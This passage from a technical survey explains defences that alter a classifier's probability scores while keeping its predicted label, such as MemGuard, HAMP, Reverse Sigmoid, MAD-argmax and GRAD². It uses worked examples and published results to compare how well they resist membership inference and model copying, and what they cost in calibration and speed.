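For a classifier with four classes and 90% accuracy, changing the probabilities without changing the label can raise the calibration error to at most 0.775 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching that maximum requires lowering the top score on correct answers and raising it on wrong ones. An owner doesn't know which answers are wrong, so a defence is unlikely to cause that much error. Cruder changes can still cause a large error. Flattening every vector until the top score is barely above 0.25 gives an error of about 0.65, while raising every top score to 1 gives 0.10.

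Obadinma and colleagues also cite research showing that people rely on a system more when its confidence scores are high, and that a few confident mistakes can seriously damage their trust in it.

Some conflict between calibration and privacy is hard to avoid. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) points out that calibration tries to make scores as informative as possible, while many defences against membership inference try to make them less so. The conflict is weaker for some other threats. Dashtbani and colleagues describe an earlier defence against adversarial inputs that alters the logits to mislead the attacker and also tries to reduce calibration error.

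Testing a defence therefore requires measuring labels and scores separately. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does this for compressed models by counting changed answers and tracking calibration error. A label-preserving defence would never change an answer, but its calibration error could be very high.

### What a distortion budget promises

Most of these defences protect score users only through the budget ε. If the L1 distance between the true and altered vectors is at most ε, no single score can move by more than ε/2, because the increases and decreases must balance. A customer who knows that ε is 0.10 and receives a score of 0.45 for malignant can conclude that the true score is between 0.40 and 0.50.

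The clinic would need a budget below 0.10 to be sure of sending the first screening patient home, because the true score of 0.05 is only 0.05 from the threshold. Tang and colleagues compare defences at a budget of 1.0, for classifiers with 10 or more classes. With two classes, the top score always lies between 0.5 and 1, so that budget would allow any vector with the right label, and the customer would learn nothing from the scores beyond the label.

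Tang and colleagues chose L1 distance as a generic measure because customers use scores for different tasks, but a larger distance does not always mean more harm in a particular task. The clinic refers the patient whether the scores are (0.55, 0.45) or (0.85, 0.15), although the distance between them is 0.60. Changing (0.85, 0.15) to (0.95, 0.05) is a distance of only 0.20, but it makes the clinic miss a patient it should have referred.

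An average budget is an even weaker limit. With an average budget of 0.10, MemGuard could move the first patient's scores by 0.80, as long as it did so with a probability of at most one in eight.

A customer can allow for the budget only if the owner discloses it, and the label guarantee doesn't require disclosure. AWS tells customers to rely on its scores. A provider that did the same while secretly altering the scores would mislead its customers. They might not notice for a long time, because an accuracy test would show nothing wrong. To detect the change, they would have to compare the scores with how often the answers were right.

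Secrecy also adds little security if the defence is sound. Jia et al. and Tang et al. both assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so an owner who accepts that assumption gives up little security by telling honest customers too.

### Next-word prediction

Language models are a hard case because most users read the text and never look at the probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If a defence keeps the top token the same in every context, greedy text doesn't change, because each token is the same and so the context for the next one is too.

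This works only because the guarantee covers every input. If a defence had a 1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would be unchanged only 13% of the time. Changing one token also alters the context for every later token.

Many systems instead sample each token at random according to its probability. Suppose that after "The sky is", a model gives "blue" 0.90, "grey" 0.07 and "green" 0.03, and a defence changes these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Greedy decoding still produces "blue", but sampling now produces "green" 30% of the time instead of 3%. The defence therefore affects the people reading the text, even though they see only words and so seem to be hard-label users.

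Average measures can also miss this kind of damage. Perplexity, a standard measure of language models, depends on the average log probability a model gives to the tokens of a test text. Dutta and colleagues point out that symmetric random noise in the log probabilities cancels out in this average, even though the text the model generates gets worse as the noise grows. Their noise could change the top token, so their result doesn't measure how much harm a label-preserving defence would do.

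Antidistillation sampling, a defence against copying language models, alters the probabilities before drawing each token, so it changes the text people read. Readers are unaffected if a service draws each token from the true probabilities and alters only the numbers it reports afterwards.

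## Hiding who was in the training data: MemGuard

MemGuard, developed by Jia and colleagues, is a defence against membership inference. The attack model that sorts probability vectors into members and non-members is itself a classifier, so adversarial inputs can fool it. MemGuard turns the probability vectors into such inputs.

The owner can't see the attacker's classifier, so the owner trains a stand-in, g, which takes a probability vector and estimates the probability that it came from a training record. To train g, the owner needs both the training records, which the owner already has, and some records that the served classifier wasn't trained on. The method relies on transferability, meaning that a change that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task.

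### Why the aim is 0.5

An owner might try to make g wrong every time, but an attacker who knew this could simply reverse every verdict. Making every vector look like a non-member's would avoid that problem, but for some inputs it would take more noise than the owner can add. Jia and colleagues therefore aim for an output of 0.5, where g can do no better than toss a coin. The owner draws the noise n at random, from a distribution that minimises

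|E[g(y + n)] − 0.5|

subject to these conditions:

- argmax(y + n) = argmax y
- y + n is a valid probability vector
- E[‖n‖₁] ≤ ε

Here E means the average over the owner's random draws, and ‖n‖₁ is the L1 norm of the noise.

If g(y) is already 0.5, the best choice is to add no noise. Otherwise the problem is too hard to solve exactly, because the owner would have to search every probability distribution over the permitted noise vectors. Jia and colleagues simplify it so that, for each query, the owner either adds nothing or adds one noise vector, r, that brings g to about 0.5 while changing the scores as little as possible. Phase I of the algorithm finds r, and Phase II computes the probability of adding it.

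### Phase I: finding the noise

Most changes to a probability vector make it invalid, because the entries no longer sum to 1 or one of them is negative. Jia and colleagues avoid this by adding a vector e to the logits z and computing ỹ = softmax(z + e). Softmax always produces a valid probability vector, so they can search over e without enforcing those constraints.

The target of 0.5 also has a simpler form. The last step in g converts a real number h into a probability with the formula g = 1/(1 + exp(−h)), so g is 0.5 exactly when h is 0. If l is the original top class, the owner looks for an e that makes this loss small:

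|h(ỹ)| + c₂ · max(0, max_{j≠l}(z_j + e_j) − (z_l + e_l)) + c₃ · ‖ỹ − y‖₁

The first term is large when g's output strongly indicates either member or non-member. The second penalizes changing the label. It is zero unless another class has a larger logit than l, and then it grows with that class's lead. The third is the distance between the true and altered scores. The constants c₂ and c₃ weight the second and third terms. Jia and colleagues fix c₂ at 10 and start c₃ at 0.1.

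The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves e a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

1. Start with e = 0, which means no noise.
2. Move e by 0.1, then check whether the label is unchanged and whether h has changed sign. Stop as soon as both are true, or give up after 300 steps.
3. If the search succeeded, save e, multiply c₃ by 10 and start again from zero. The larger c₃ pushes the next search towards a smaller distortion.
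4. If the search failed, return the e saved from the previous round. If no round has succeeded, return zero.

Step 2 checks for a change in the sign of h because h will almost never be exactly 0. When the steps are small, h should be close to 0 just after its sign changes. For example, if a step takes h from 0.05 to −0.03, g goes from 0.512 to 0.493.

At this point, the published pseudocode mistakenly resets e to zero before saving it, so following it literally would return zero noise for every query. The comment next to the return step describes the procedure given here.

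### Why the label never changes

The penalty term doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose one step takes h from 3 to 0.5 but also puts the logit for "wolf" 0.2 above the logit for "dog". The first term of the loss falls by 2.5 and the penalty rises by 10 × 0.2 = 2. Ignoring the distance term, the loss falls by 0.5 even though the label has changed. A larger c₂ would make this rarer but wouldn't rule it out.

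The checks guarantee that the label stays the same because the algorithm goes back to the last noise vector that passed them. The first saved vector is zero noise, which leaves the label unchanged, so the algorithm always has a valid vector to return.

Jia and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. When they fixed c₂ at different values and searched over c₃, the defence worked almost equally well each time, because any vector that passes the check has a penalty of zero. The defence was less effective when they fixed c₃ at 1 and searched over c₂.

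The checks protect the customer but not the people in the training data. If no vector in the label-preserving region for "dog" brings g to 0.5, or if the search misses one that does, the owner sends the true scores and that record gets no protection.

### Phase II: deciding whether to add it

Let d be the L1 distance between y and y + r. The owner adds r with probability

p = 0 if |g(y) − 0.5| ≤ |g(y + r) − 0.5|, and p = min(ε/d, 1) otherwise.

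So the owner adds no noise if it wouldn't bring g closer to 0.5, and otherwise adds it as often as the budget allows.

Suppose the classifier gives a training photograph the scores (0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) for dog, wolf, fox and cat, and g outputs 0.9. Phase I finds the vector (0.35, 0.33, 0.16, 0.16), for which g outputs 0.5. The distance d is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.2. With a budget of ε = 0.6, the owner adds the noise with probability 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

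The average distortion is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which equals the budget. The average output of g is 0.7, which is better than 0.9 but still above 0.5. Reaching 0.5 would require a budget of 1.2.

"Dog" has the highest score in both vectors, so the customer gets the right label whichever one the owner sends. But the distortion is either 0 or 1.2, so half the time the customer receives scores that differ from the true ones by twice the budget.

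### Why the same photograph always gets the same answer

If the owner made a new random draw for each query, an attacker could send the same photograph many times and see both vectors. An attacker who knows the defence and its budget could then easily work out which one is true. They can compute the distance d between the vectors, and from it p, without knowing which is which. Suppose d = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, so that p = 0.25. If one vector comes back 27 times in 100 queries and the other 73 times, the first is almost certainly the altered one. Counting fails only when p is close to 0.5, as in the earlier example.

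Jia and colleagues address this with one-time randomness, which makes the draw depend on the input. The owner rounds every number in the input to a coarse grid, computes a hash of the result (a scrambled code that is always the same for the same data) and uses the hash to seed a random number generator. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the owner adds the noise if this number is below p. Sending the same photograph again therefore returns the same vector. The rounding is meant to stop an attacker from getting a new draw by changing a pixel very slightly.

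The attacker can compute the random number too, since the hash function and the generator aren't secret. But the attacker can't compute p without seeing both vectors, and so can't tell whether the number is above or below p.

Rounding does not help when the data consist of yes-or-no answers, because flipping a single answer always gives a new hash and a new draw. One-time randomness also makes the average distortion budget less reassuring for the customer. If the draw distorts the scores for a particular photograph, every later query with that photograph will return the same distorted scores.

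### The original results

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on the same datasets as model stacking: Location (5,010 records of check-ins), Texas100 (67,330 hospital records) and CH-MNIST (5,000 tissue images). They trained the served classifiers on 1,000 records each for Location and CH-MNIST and on 10,000 for Texas100. They trained the attacker's classifier and g on separate records. They then measured how often each attack correctly identified records as members or non-members, using equal numbers of each.

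| | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the served classifier** | | | |
| Training records | 100.0% | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| New records | 60.32% | 51.59% | 72.0% |
| **Accuracy of attacks, no defence** | | | |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Neural network | 73.0% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 73.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| NSH | 81.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 64.6% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
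| Neural network with rounding | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.0% |

The neural network and random forest attacks learn from a shadow model's scores, sorted from largest to smallest. The NSH attack (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr) uses the label as well as the scores, and its attacker already knows 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members.

The last two attacks are adaptive. In the first, the attacker runs Phase I on the shadow model's scores and trains on both the true and the altered vectors, hoping to recognise members despite the noise. In the second, the attacker rounds every score to one decimal place to remove small alterations, and trains on rounded scores as well.

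Every attack became less accurate as the budget grew. On Location, all of them fell to chance at a budget of about 0.8. On CH-MNIST, NSH fell to chance at about 0.3 and the others at about 0.7. These budgets are large, since the L1 distance between two probability vectors can't exceed 2. A distance of 0.8 means the owner has moved 0.4 of the total probability from some classes to others. A customer who relies on the scores would notice the change if they could compare them with the true ones.

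Jia and colleagues also compared members and non-members by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With a budget of 1, the largest gap between the two groups' distributions fell from 0.41 to 0.05 on Texas100 and from 0.30 to 0.06 on CH-MNIST. On Location it fell only from 0.27 to 0.11.

There is good evidence that the noise transfers from g to other classifiers. The random forest works quite differently from a neural network, and the noise still worked against it. Changing g from three hidden layers to two or four also made little difference on Location.

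For the same average distortion, MemGuard reduced the neural network attack's accuracy more than the older defences did. However, Jia and colleagues measured distortion as distance from the undefended classifier's scores. Several of the older defences retrain the classifier to overfit less, and any resulting change in the scores counts as distortion, even if the new scores are more accurate. The comparison with random noise, which takes an arbitrary score vector and swaps its top score into the predicted class's position, is fairer. This method gives a worse trade-off between privacy and distortion than MemGuard, so the optimisation does seem to help.

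The narrow range of attacks tested is a bigger weakness. Both adaptive attacks stay close to the original method of training a neural network on sorted scores, and none of the attacks simply checks whether the predicted label is correct. Song and Mittal later reached much higher attack accuracy against defended models and concluded that the evaluation had neglected strategic adversaries. Jia and colleagues advise choosing a budget by plotting each attack's accuracy against ε and picking the smallest ε that brings them all below some threshold, but a budget chosen this way may not protect against attacks that weren't tested.

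MemGuard's optimisation also makes it slow. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, timed it on three classifiers and found that queries took on average about 7,600 times as long to answer as with no defence.

### Prediction purification

Yang and colleagues replace the search with a second neural network, the purifier. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They train it only on score vectors from records outside the classifier's training set, so it learns the patterns typical of non-members. It then adjusts every vector to fit those patterns, which makes members' scores look more like non-members'. Answering a query takes only about 1.6 times as long as with no defence.

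On a classifier of shopping records, the most thoroughly trained version of the purifier lowered the accuracy of the NSH attack from 70.36% to 58.13%. The purifier also hindered model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct an input from the classifier's scores. On a face-recognition classifier, the error in the reconstructed photographs rose about fourfold.

The purifier doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. Its training loss includes a penalty for changing the top class, much like the second term in MemGuard's loss, but nothing checks the result. The penalty usually works well, and the classifiers lost less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. But it fails badly when the purifier's training data are unsuitable. Accuracy fell from 77.68% to 50.30% when Yang and colleagues trained the face classifier's purifier on scores for pictures of animals and vehicles,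 and from 84.36% to 7.68% when they trained the shopping classifier's purifier on randomly generated records. A final check of the label, like MemGuard's, would prevent these losses.

*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a successor to MemGuard, deliberately gives up the guarantee that the top-1 prediction stays the same. Its "label swapper" picks some of the training records at random and returns their second most probable class instead of the first, to make the classifier do as badly on its training records as on new ones. The face classifier got 100% of training records and 77.68% of new ones right, so the defence swaps the labels of about 22% of the training records. The wrong answers therefore go to people whose privacy the defence protects, if they use the service with the same photograph.

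### Keeping the order and replacing the numbers

Other defences need no check because they keep the classes in their original order. *One Parameter Defense* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2022) randomises the scores with a mechanism from differential privacy, rescales them to sum to 1 and preserves their ranking. The predicted label therefore never changes, whatever the input or random draw, and the owner chooses only one setting, which controls the amount of noise.

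Differential privacy normally limits how much any single training record can affect the probability of any output. A defence that always preserves the label doesn't seem able to meet this limit. Suppose that removing one person's record from the training data would change the classifier's answer from "dog" to "wolf". The defence would then return "dog" with certainty if the record was there and never if it wasn't. Its random noise can hide the record's effect on the size of the scores, but not on which score is highest.

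HAMP, which Chen and Pattabiraman introduced in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), goes further and discards the original scores. For each query, the owner also runs the classifier on a random input, such as an image of random pixels, and rearranges the resulting scores to match the order of the real ones. If the real scores are (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the random input gets (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the customer receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Sending the query again gives new numbers in the same order, so averaging them reveals only the ranking of the true scores. Customers who use the scores also learn only this ranking.

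This step keeps every label, but HAMP also retrains the classifier to be less confident on its training records, which changes some labels. The guarantee therefore covers the retrained classifier, not the original. Chen and Pattabiraman found that accuracy fell by an average of 0.46 percentage points across five datasets. The share of members that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000 fell from 13.48% to 0.8%. The test was stricter than MemGuard's because these attackers knew the defence and trained shadow models with it. However, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that a later label-only attack identified 28.5% of deliberately mislabelled training records at the same false-alarm rate.

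### Recent defences without the guarantee

Several newer defences go back to adding random noise. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, propose DynaNoise, which adds more noise to confident answers because those are more likely to give a member away. If H is the entropy of the scores and K is the number of classes, the variance of the noise on each logit is

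σ² = σ₀² × (1 + λ(1 − H/ln K)),

where σ₀² is the minimum variance and λ sets how much confidence matters. The owner then applies a softmax temperature above 1. Confident answers usually have a wide gap between the top two logits, so the extra noise falls where it is least likely to change the label. But the noise is Gaussian, so some labels will still change.

Forough and Haddadi's accuracy figures show the difference between this and a real guarantee.

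| Dataset | No defence | MemGuard | HAMP | DynaNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 78.75% | 78.75% | 74.22% | 78.07% |
| ImageNet-10 (images) | 79.58% | 79.58% | 65.88% | 79.62% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.35% | 86.35% | 89.00% | 86.12% |

MemGuard's accuracy is identical to the undefended classifier's on all three datasets. DynaNoise's is slightly lower on two and slightly higher on one, and a change in either direction shows that some predicted labels changed. HAMP's figures reflect its retraining of the classifier, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet-10 far more than in any of Chen and Pattabiraman's own tests.

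DynaNoise offered much better protection than MemGuard in the same experiments. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used a shadow model was right 63.87% of the time with no defence, 61.22% with MemGuard and 50.53% with DynaNoise. However, the attackers weren't adaptive, because they always trained their shadow models without a defence. Forough and Haddadi also assume that attackers can't repeat a query often, since averaging the answers would remove the noise. They suggest storing each answer and reusing it, which would have the same effect as MemGuard's one-time randomness for exact repeats.

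*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes adding Laplace noise to the logits of classifiers that detect harmful content. Small amounts were enough to hide the differences in confidence that the attack relied on, although the amount needed varied between models. Laplace noise can't guarantee that the label stays the same either, and large draws are more common than with Gaussian noise. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, noise with a scale of 0.5 changes the label 13.5% of the time. In a content filter, a changed label could let a harmful message through or block a harmless one.

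NMID, a defence for models that look for security flaws in software, can change the top-1 label. According to *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025), it overwrites the largest logit with zero and then adds noise. If the logits for dog, wolf, fox and cat are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first step changes them to 0, 2, 1 and 0, so "wolf" is on top even before the noise is added. The model's internal prediction is still "dog", and the owner could send that label separately, but a customer who took the highest returned score would get the wrong class.

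## Making the scores misleading to someone copying the model

Altered scores can also hinder model extraction. The owner returns scores that are bad training data for a copy but leave the model's top prediction unchanged for every input.

Take the photograph with the true scores (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) for dog, wolf, fox and cat. Copiers usually train by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

−Σₖ ỹₖ ln fₖ,

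where ỹₖ is the returned score for class k and fₖ is the copy's current score. Each training step pushes the copy's logit for class k in proportion to ỹₖ − fₖ. If the copy starts at 0.25 for every class, the true scores push "dog" up by 0.25 and "cat" down by 0.20. If the owner returns (0.31, 0.29, 0.15, 0.25) instead, "dog" rises by only 0.06 and "cat" doesn't move.

A copy that reproduced the altered scores perfectly would still predict the right labels, because "dog" is first in both vectors. But copies are never perfect. An error of 0.02 in the gap between "dog" and "wolf" is enough to change the predicted label with the altered scores, whereas it would take an error of about 0.20 with the true ones.

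### Rounding and truncation

The simplest defences give the copier less detail. Tramèr and colleagues tried rounding the scores of decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests and give the same score to every input that reaches the same leaf. Their attack used the score to identify the leaf. Rounding can give different leaves the same score, but two of the trees were as easy to copy as before until the scores were rounded to two decimal places.

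Truncation means returning only the largest few scores. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reports that OpenAI's language-model service returned only the top 2% of scores, and AI21 Studio's only the top 0.03%.

Both methods keep the label, except that rounding can create ties.

Raising the softmax temperature also keeps the label, but it can help someone copying the model. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) tested a news article classifier and found that a copy trained on scores softened with a temperature of 5 did better than one trained on the original scores. It also tried random noise, which hindered copying only when it badly damaged the service. Softening probably helps the copier because it enlarges the small scores without reordering them. *ADS-C* (2026) notes that researchers think training on scores works better than training on labels because the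 scores reveal how the classes relate. Since softening makes that information easier to see, a good defence should make it wrong instead.

### Reverse Sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a fixed formula called Reverse Sigmoid, which needs no search and hardly slows the service down:

ỹⱼ = α [yⱼ − β (s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)].

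Here s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function, and s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse. The owner sets β, which controls the size of the change, and γ, which controls its shape. The factor α makes the scores sum to 1.

With two classes, α is always 1, so the effect is easy to calculate. For β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the top score changes like this:

| True top score | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
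|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned top score | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The returned score rises until the true score reaches about 0.95, and then falls. A copier who receives 0.78 can't tell whether the true score was 0.87 or 0.99. Each of the K class scores may have two possible originals, so one answer can match up to 2^K sets of true scores. A copier who trains on the returned scores without correcting them gets a model that is less confident about the clearest photographs than about slightly blurry ones.

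Lee and colleagues list keeping the top class on top as a requirement and call the defence accuracy-preserving, but the formula does not enforce this. If β is at most 1 and γ is below 1, a class with more than half of the probability keeps its lead, because before rescaling its score stays above 0.5 and the others stay below. When no class has a majority, the label can change, because the formula raises a score near 0 to nearly β/2. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the formula changes the vector (0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.00) so that "dog", the original top class, gets 0.29 and "cat", originally the least likely, gets 0.31 and becomes the label.

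Lee and colleagues measured how often the defended classifier and a copy made with 19,200 queries each gave the same label as the original classifier. They also tested random noise that preserves the ranking of the classes.

| Dataset | Labels kept by Reverse Sigmoid | Copy's agreement, no defence | Copy's agreement, Reverse Sigmoid | Copy's agreement, ranking-preserving noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
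| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 93% | 68% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 99% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 85% | 82% | 40% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 100% | 48% | 2% | 23% |
| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | 99% | 62% | 37% | 55% |
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 100% | 84% | 60% | 76% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence changed about 15% of the labels, but accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, so an owner who checked accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes.

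Agreement is perfect on CIFAR-100 even though a classifier with 100 classes often gives no class a majority of the probability. The owner can use a much smaller β there, because dozens of near-zero scores each gain a little and these gains add up to a large total. To reach about the same maximum distortion, Tang and colleagues needed a β of 0.21 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.02 on CIFAR-100.

Lee and colleagues' main result, that the defence cuts the copy's accuracy by at least 20%, partly reflects how they chose its settings. They searched for settings that achieved a 20% drop and then picked the ones that distorted the scores least. The ranking-preserving noise is a useful comparison because it kept every label. It was almost as effective as Reverse Sigmoid on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on Fashion-MNIST.

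Knowing the formula doesn't necessarily help the copier. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues tried adding the same Reverse Sigmoid layer to the copy, and it agreed with the original 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error raised agreement to 18%.

Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a variant called Deception, which applies Reverse Sigmoid only when the top score is above a threshold β and otherwise returns almost unaltered scores. They impose no label constraint, but if β is between 0.5 and 1 and γ is below 1, the defence changes scores substantially only when the top score is above 0.5, and Reverse Sigmoid can't change the label in those cases. Deception also distorts the scores less than ordinary Reverse Sigmoid does. With an L1 limit of 0.9 and at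 most one extra percentage point of error in the service, it raised a copied traffic-sign classifier's error from 7.18% to 21.69%, compared with 14.23% for ordinary Reverse Sigmoid.

### MAD-argmax

Reverse Sigmoid treats every class the same way. Orekondy and colleagues' defence, MAD (maximising angular deviation), instead calculates for each query the change that would most damage the copy. The MAD-argmax version keeps the label.

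A training step moves the copy's weights in some direction. Let G be a matrix with one row per class, where each row is the direction that would make that class more probable. The step is then Gᵀỹ, a sum of these directions weighted by the returned scores. The owner looks for the ỹ that turns the step furthest from the one that the true scores would have caused:

maximise ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

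subject to these conditions:

- ỹ is a valid probability vector
- the distance from y to ỹ is at most ε
- argmax ỹ = argmax y

Both steps are scaled to length 1, so only their directions matter. If θ is the angle between them, the objective equals 2(1 − cos θ), which increases with θ.

The owner can't compute G because the copy is on someone else's computer. Orekondy and colleagues use a surrogate, a network that stands in for the copy. They find that an untrained network with random weights works better than partly trained ones, and suggest that a surrogate with a high loss gives more useful directions.

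For each query, the owner computes G on the surrogate, tries the corners of the label-preserving region, and picks the corner y* that turns the step most. The owner then returns

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*,

where α is ε divided by the distance from y to y*, or 1 if that is smaller. The published pseudocode takes the larger of the two numbers, which must be a slip.

This simplified example covers only how one step changes the copy's four logits, and it supposes the surrogate gives every class 0.25. For the scores (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), the true step is (0.25, 0.05, −0.10, −0.20). The corner that turns this step most is (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓), whose step is about 100 degrees from the true one. The corner is 0.93 from the original scores in L1 distance, so a budget of 0.4 lets the owner move the scores 43% of the way there. The customer receives (0.43, 0.17, 0.23, 0.17), and the copy's step turns by 35 degrees.

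Moving towards (½, 0, 0, ½) with the same budget would have given a better answer, (0.50, 0.17, 0.08, 0.25), with a turn of 45 degrees. The method, which Orekondy and colleagues describe as a heuristic, picks the best corner before it takes the budget into account.

The label guarantee holds even if the search doesn't find the best answer, because the label-preserving region is convex and so contains every point between y and y*. If the original margin was m, "dog" still leads by at least (1 − α)m. A tie is possible only when α = 1, when the budget is large enough to reach the corner. For this photograph, that would happen with a budget of 0.4 if the search picked (½, ½, 0, 0).

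Orekondy and colleagues tested the defence on six image classifiers, against a copier who sent 50,000 images from an unrelated dataset. Without a defence, the copies were often good, and one reached 74.6% accuracy on the 256 kinds of object in Caltech256, compared with 80.0% for the original. MAD-argmax and Reverse Sigmoid both reduced the accuracy of copies trained on the scores by at least 20% on all six datasets, and MAD-argmax usually did so with less distortion. When both methods changed the MNIST scores by an average L1 distance of 1.0, Reverse Sigmoid left the scores close to uniform, with an average entropy of 3.02 out of a possible 3.32, compared with 1.79 for MAD-argmax.

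The choice of direction matters. When Orekondy and colleagues moved the scores towards a random corner instead, the defence worked poorly.

The main drawback is speed, because computing G takes one backward pass through the surrogate for each class. Even without the label constraint, the average response time rose from 1.9 to 8.6 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9 to 816 milliseconds on Caltech256.

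### GRAD²: faster, but without the constraint

Mazeika and colleagues avoid most of this cost with a defence called GRAD². The owner picks a fixed direction z and tries to push the copy's weights that way:

maximise ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩, subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε, with ỹ a valid probability vector.

The objective is the sum of ỹₖcₖ over all classes, where cₖ is the value of class k and c = Gz. To maximize it, the owner takes probability from the class with the lowest value, then from the next lowest, and gives it all to the class with the highest value, until ε/2 has moved or the highest-valued class has all the probability. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this is optimal. They also compute c without computing G, which adds about as much compute as three forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

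They set every entry of z to 1. This direction is arbitrary, but it is the same for every query, so the pushes add up over training. If each query had its own direction, some of the pushes would cancel.

GRAD² doesn't guarantee that the top label stays the same. If "dog" has the lowest value and "wolf" the highest, a budget of 0.4 lets it change (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05), and the customer gets "wolf" instead of "dog". Mazeika and colleagues accept this and report results for different limits on the service's extra error. When they allowed one extra percentage point on CIFAR-10, GRAD² raised the error of a copy trained on similar images from 9.0% to 16.4%, while MAD raised it to 12.6%.

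They also argue that a defence shouldn't be judged good merely because it keeps the service's accuracy. Raising the temperature also keeps accuracy, but it destroys the information in the scores. They left Reverse Sigmoid out of some comparisons because its L1 distance was above 1.0.

The surrogate is a weak point in these results. Mazeika and colleagues train it on the copier's own queries and assume for simplicity that all of them arrive before the owner answers any. Khaled and colleagues call training on these queries impractical because the service would need enough hardware to train a model while answering customers. They also measured a longer delay than three extra passes would suggest. GRAD² took 4.1 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 21.8 on CIFAR-100, while MAD took 58 and 499. Without a defence, each query took about 0.1 milliseconds.

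### The noise transition matrix

*Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, by Wu, Fu and colleagues, describes a defense in which the model's owner does the heavy computation in advance. The owner trains a table of numbers, T, with one row and one column per class, and answers every query with ỹ = yT, where y is the model's original probabilities. Each row sets how one class's probability is divided among all the classes. If the row for "dog" is (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15), a photograph to which the model gives a "dog" probability of 1 gets those four scores.

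Training a copy on these altered scores is much like training on photographs with wrong labels, where, for example, 30% of the dogs are labelled "wolf". To find a T that harms the copy, Wu and colleagues alternate between training a surrogate copy on the altered scores and adjusting T to make the surrogate perform worse.

They try to keep the original label only through a term in the training loss that rewards a high score for that class. Suppose the row for "wolf" is (0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10), for "fox" (0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10) and for "cat" (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70). Each class has the largest value in its own row. The confident vector (0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) still gives "dog", but the label for (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) changes to "wolf", which now scores 0.40 to 0.25 for "dog".

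With three or more classes, the only matrices that keep every label are those that mix the true scores with a uniform distribution, so that ỹₖ = (1 − a)yₖ + a/K for some fixed a. This is because ties must stay ties. The vectors (½, ½, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) must both still give "dog" and "wolf" equal scores after the change, which is possible only if the row for "fox" gives equal shares to "dog" and "wolf". Repeating the argument for other groups of classes shows that every row must share its noise equally and that all rows must have the same amount of noise. A matrix that relies on treating classes unequally therefore can't guarantee the label.

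Unequal treatment makes the defence effective. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compared a trained matrix with a uniform one that had the same noise rate. The copy reached 32% accuracy with the trained matrix and 71% with the uniform one, while the service's own accuracy was 93.9% and 94.8% respectively.

The trained matrix reduced the copy's accuracy from 85.2% to 61.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 48.9% to 19.1% on CUB200, which has 200 species of bird, while lowering the service's own accuracy by one percentage point. For the same loss in the service's accuracy, GRAD² left the copies at 77.4% and 35.7%. The advantage was smaller when the copier's images resembled the training data, with the CIFAR-10 copy falling only from 91.8% to 84.1%. In its appendix, *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* also tests copiers who have no photographs and generate their own inputs. One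 such copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 90.6% to 65.2% when the service lost two percentage points of accuracy.

### ModelGuard-W: the constraint as part of the problem

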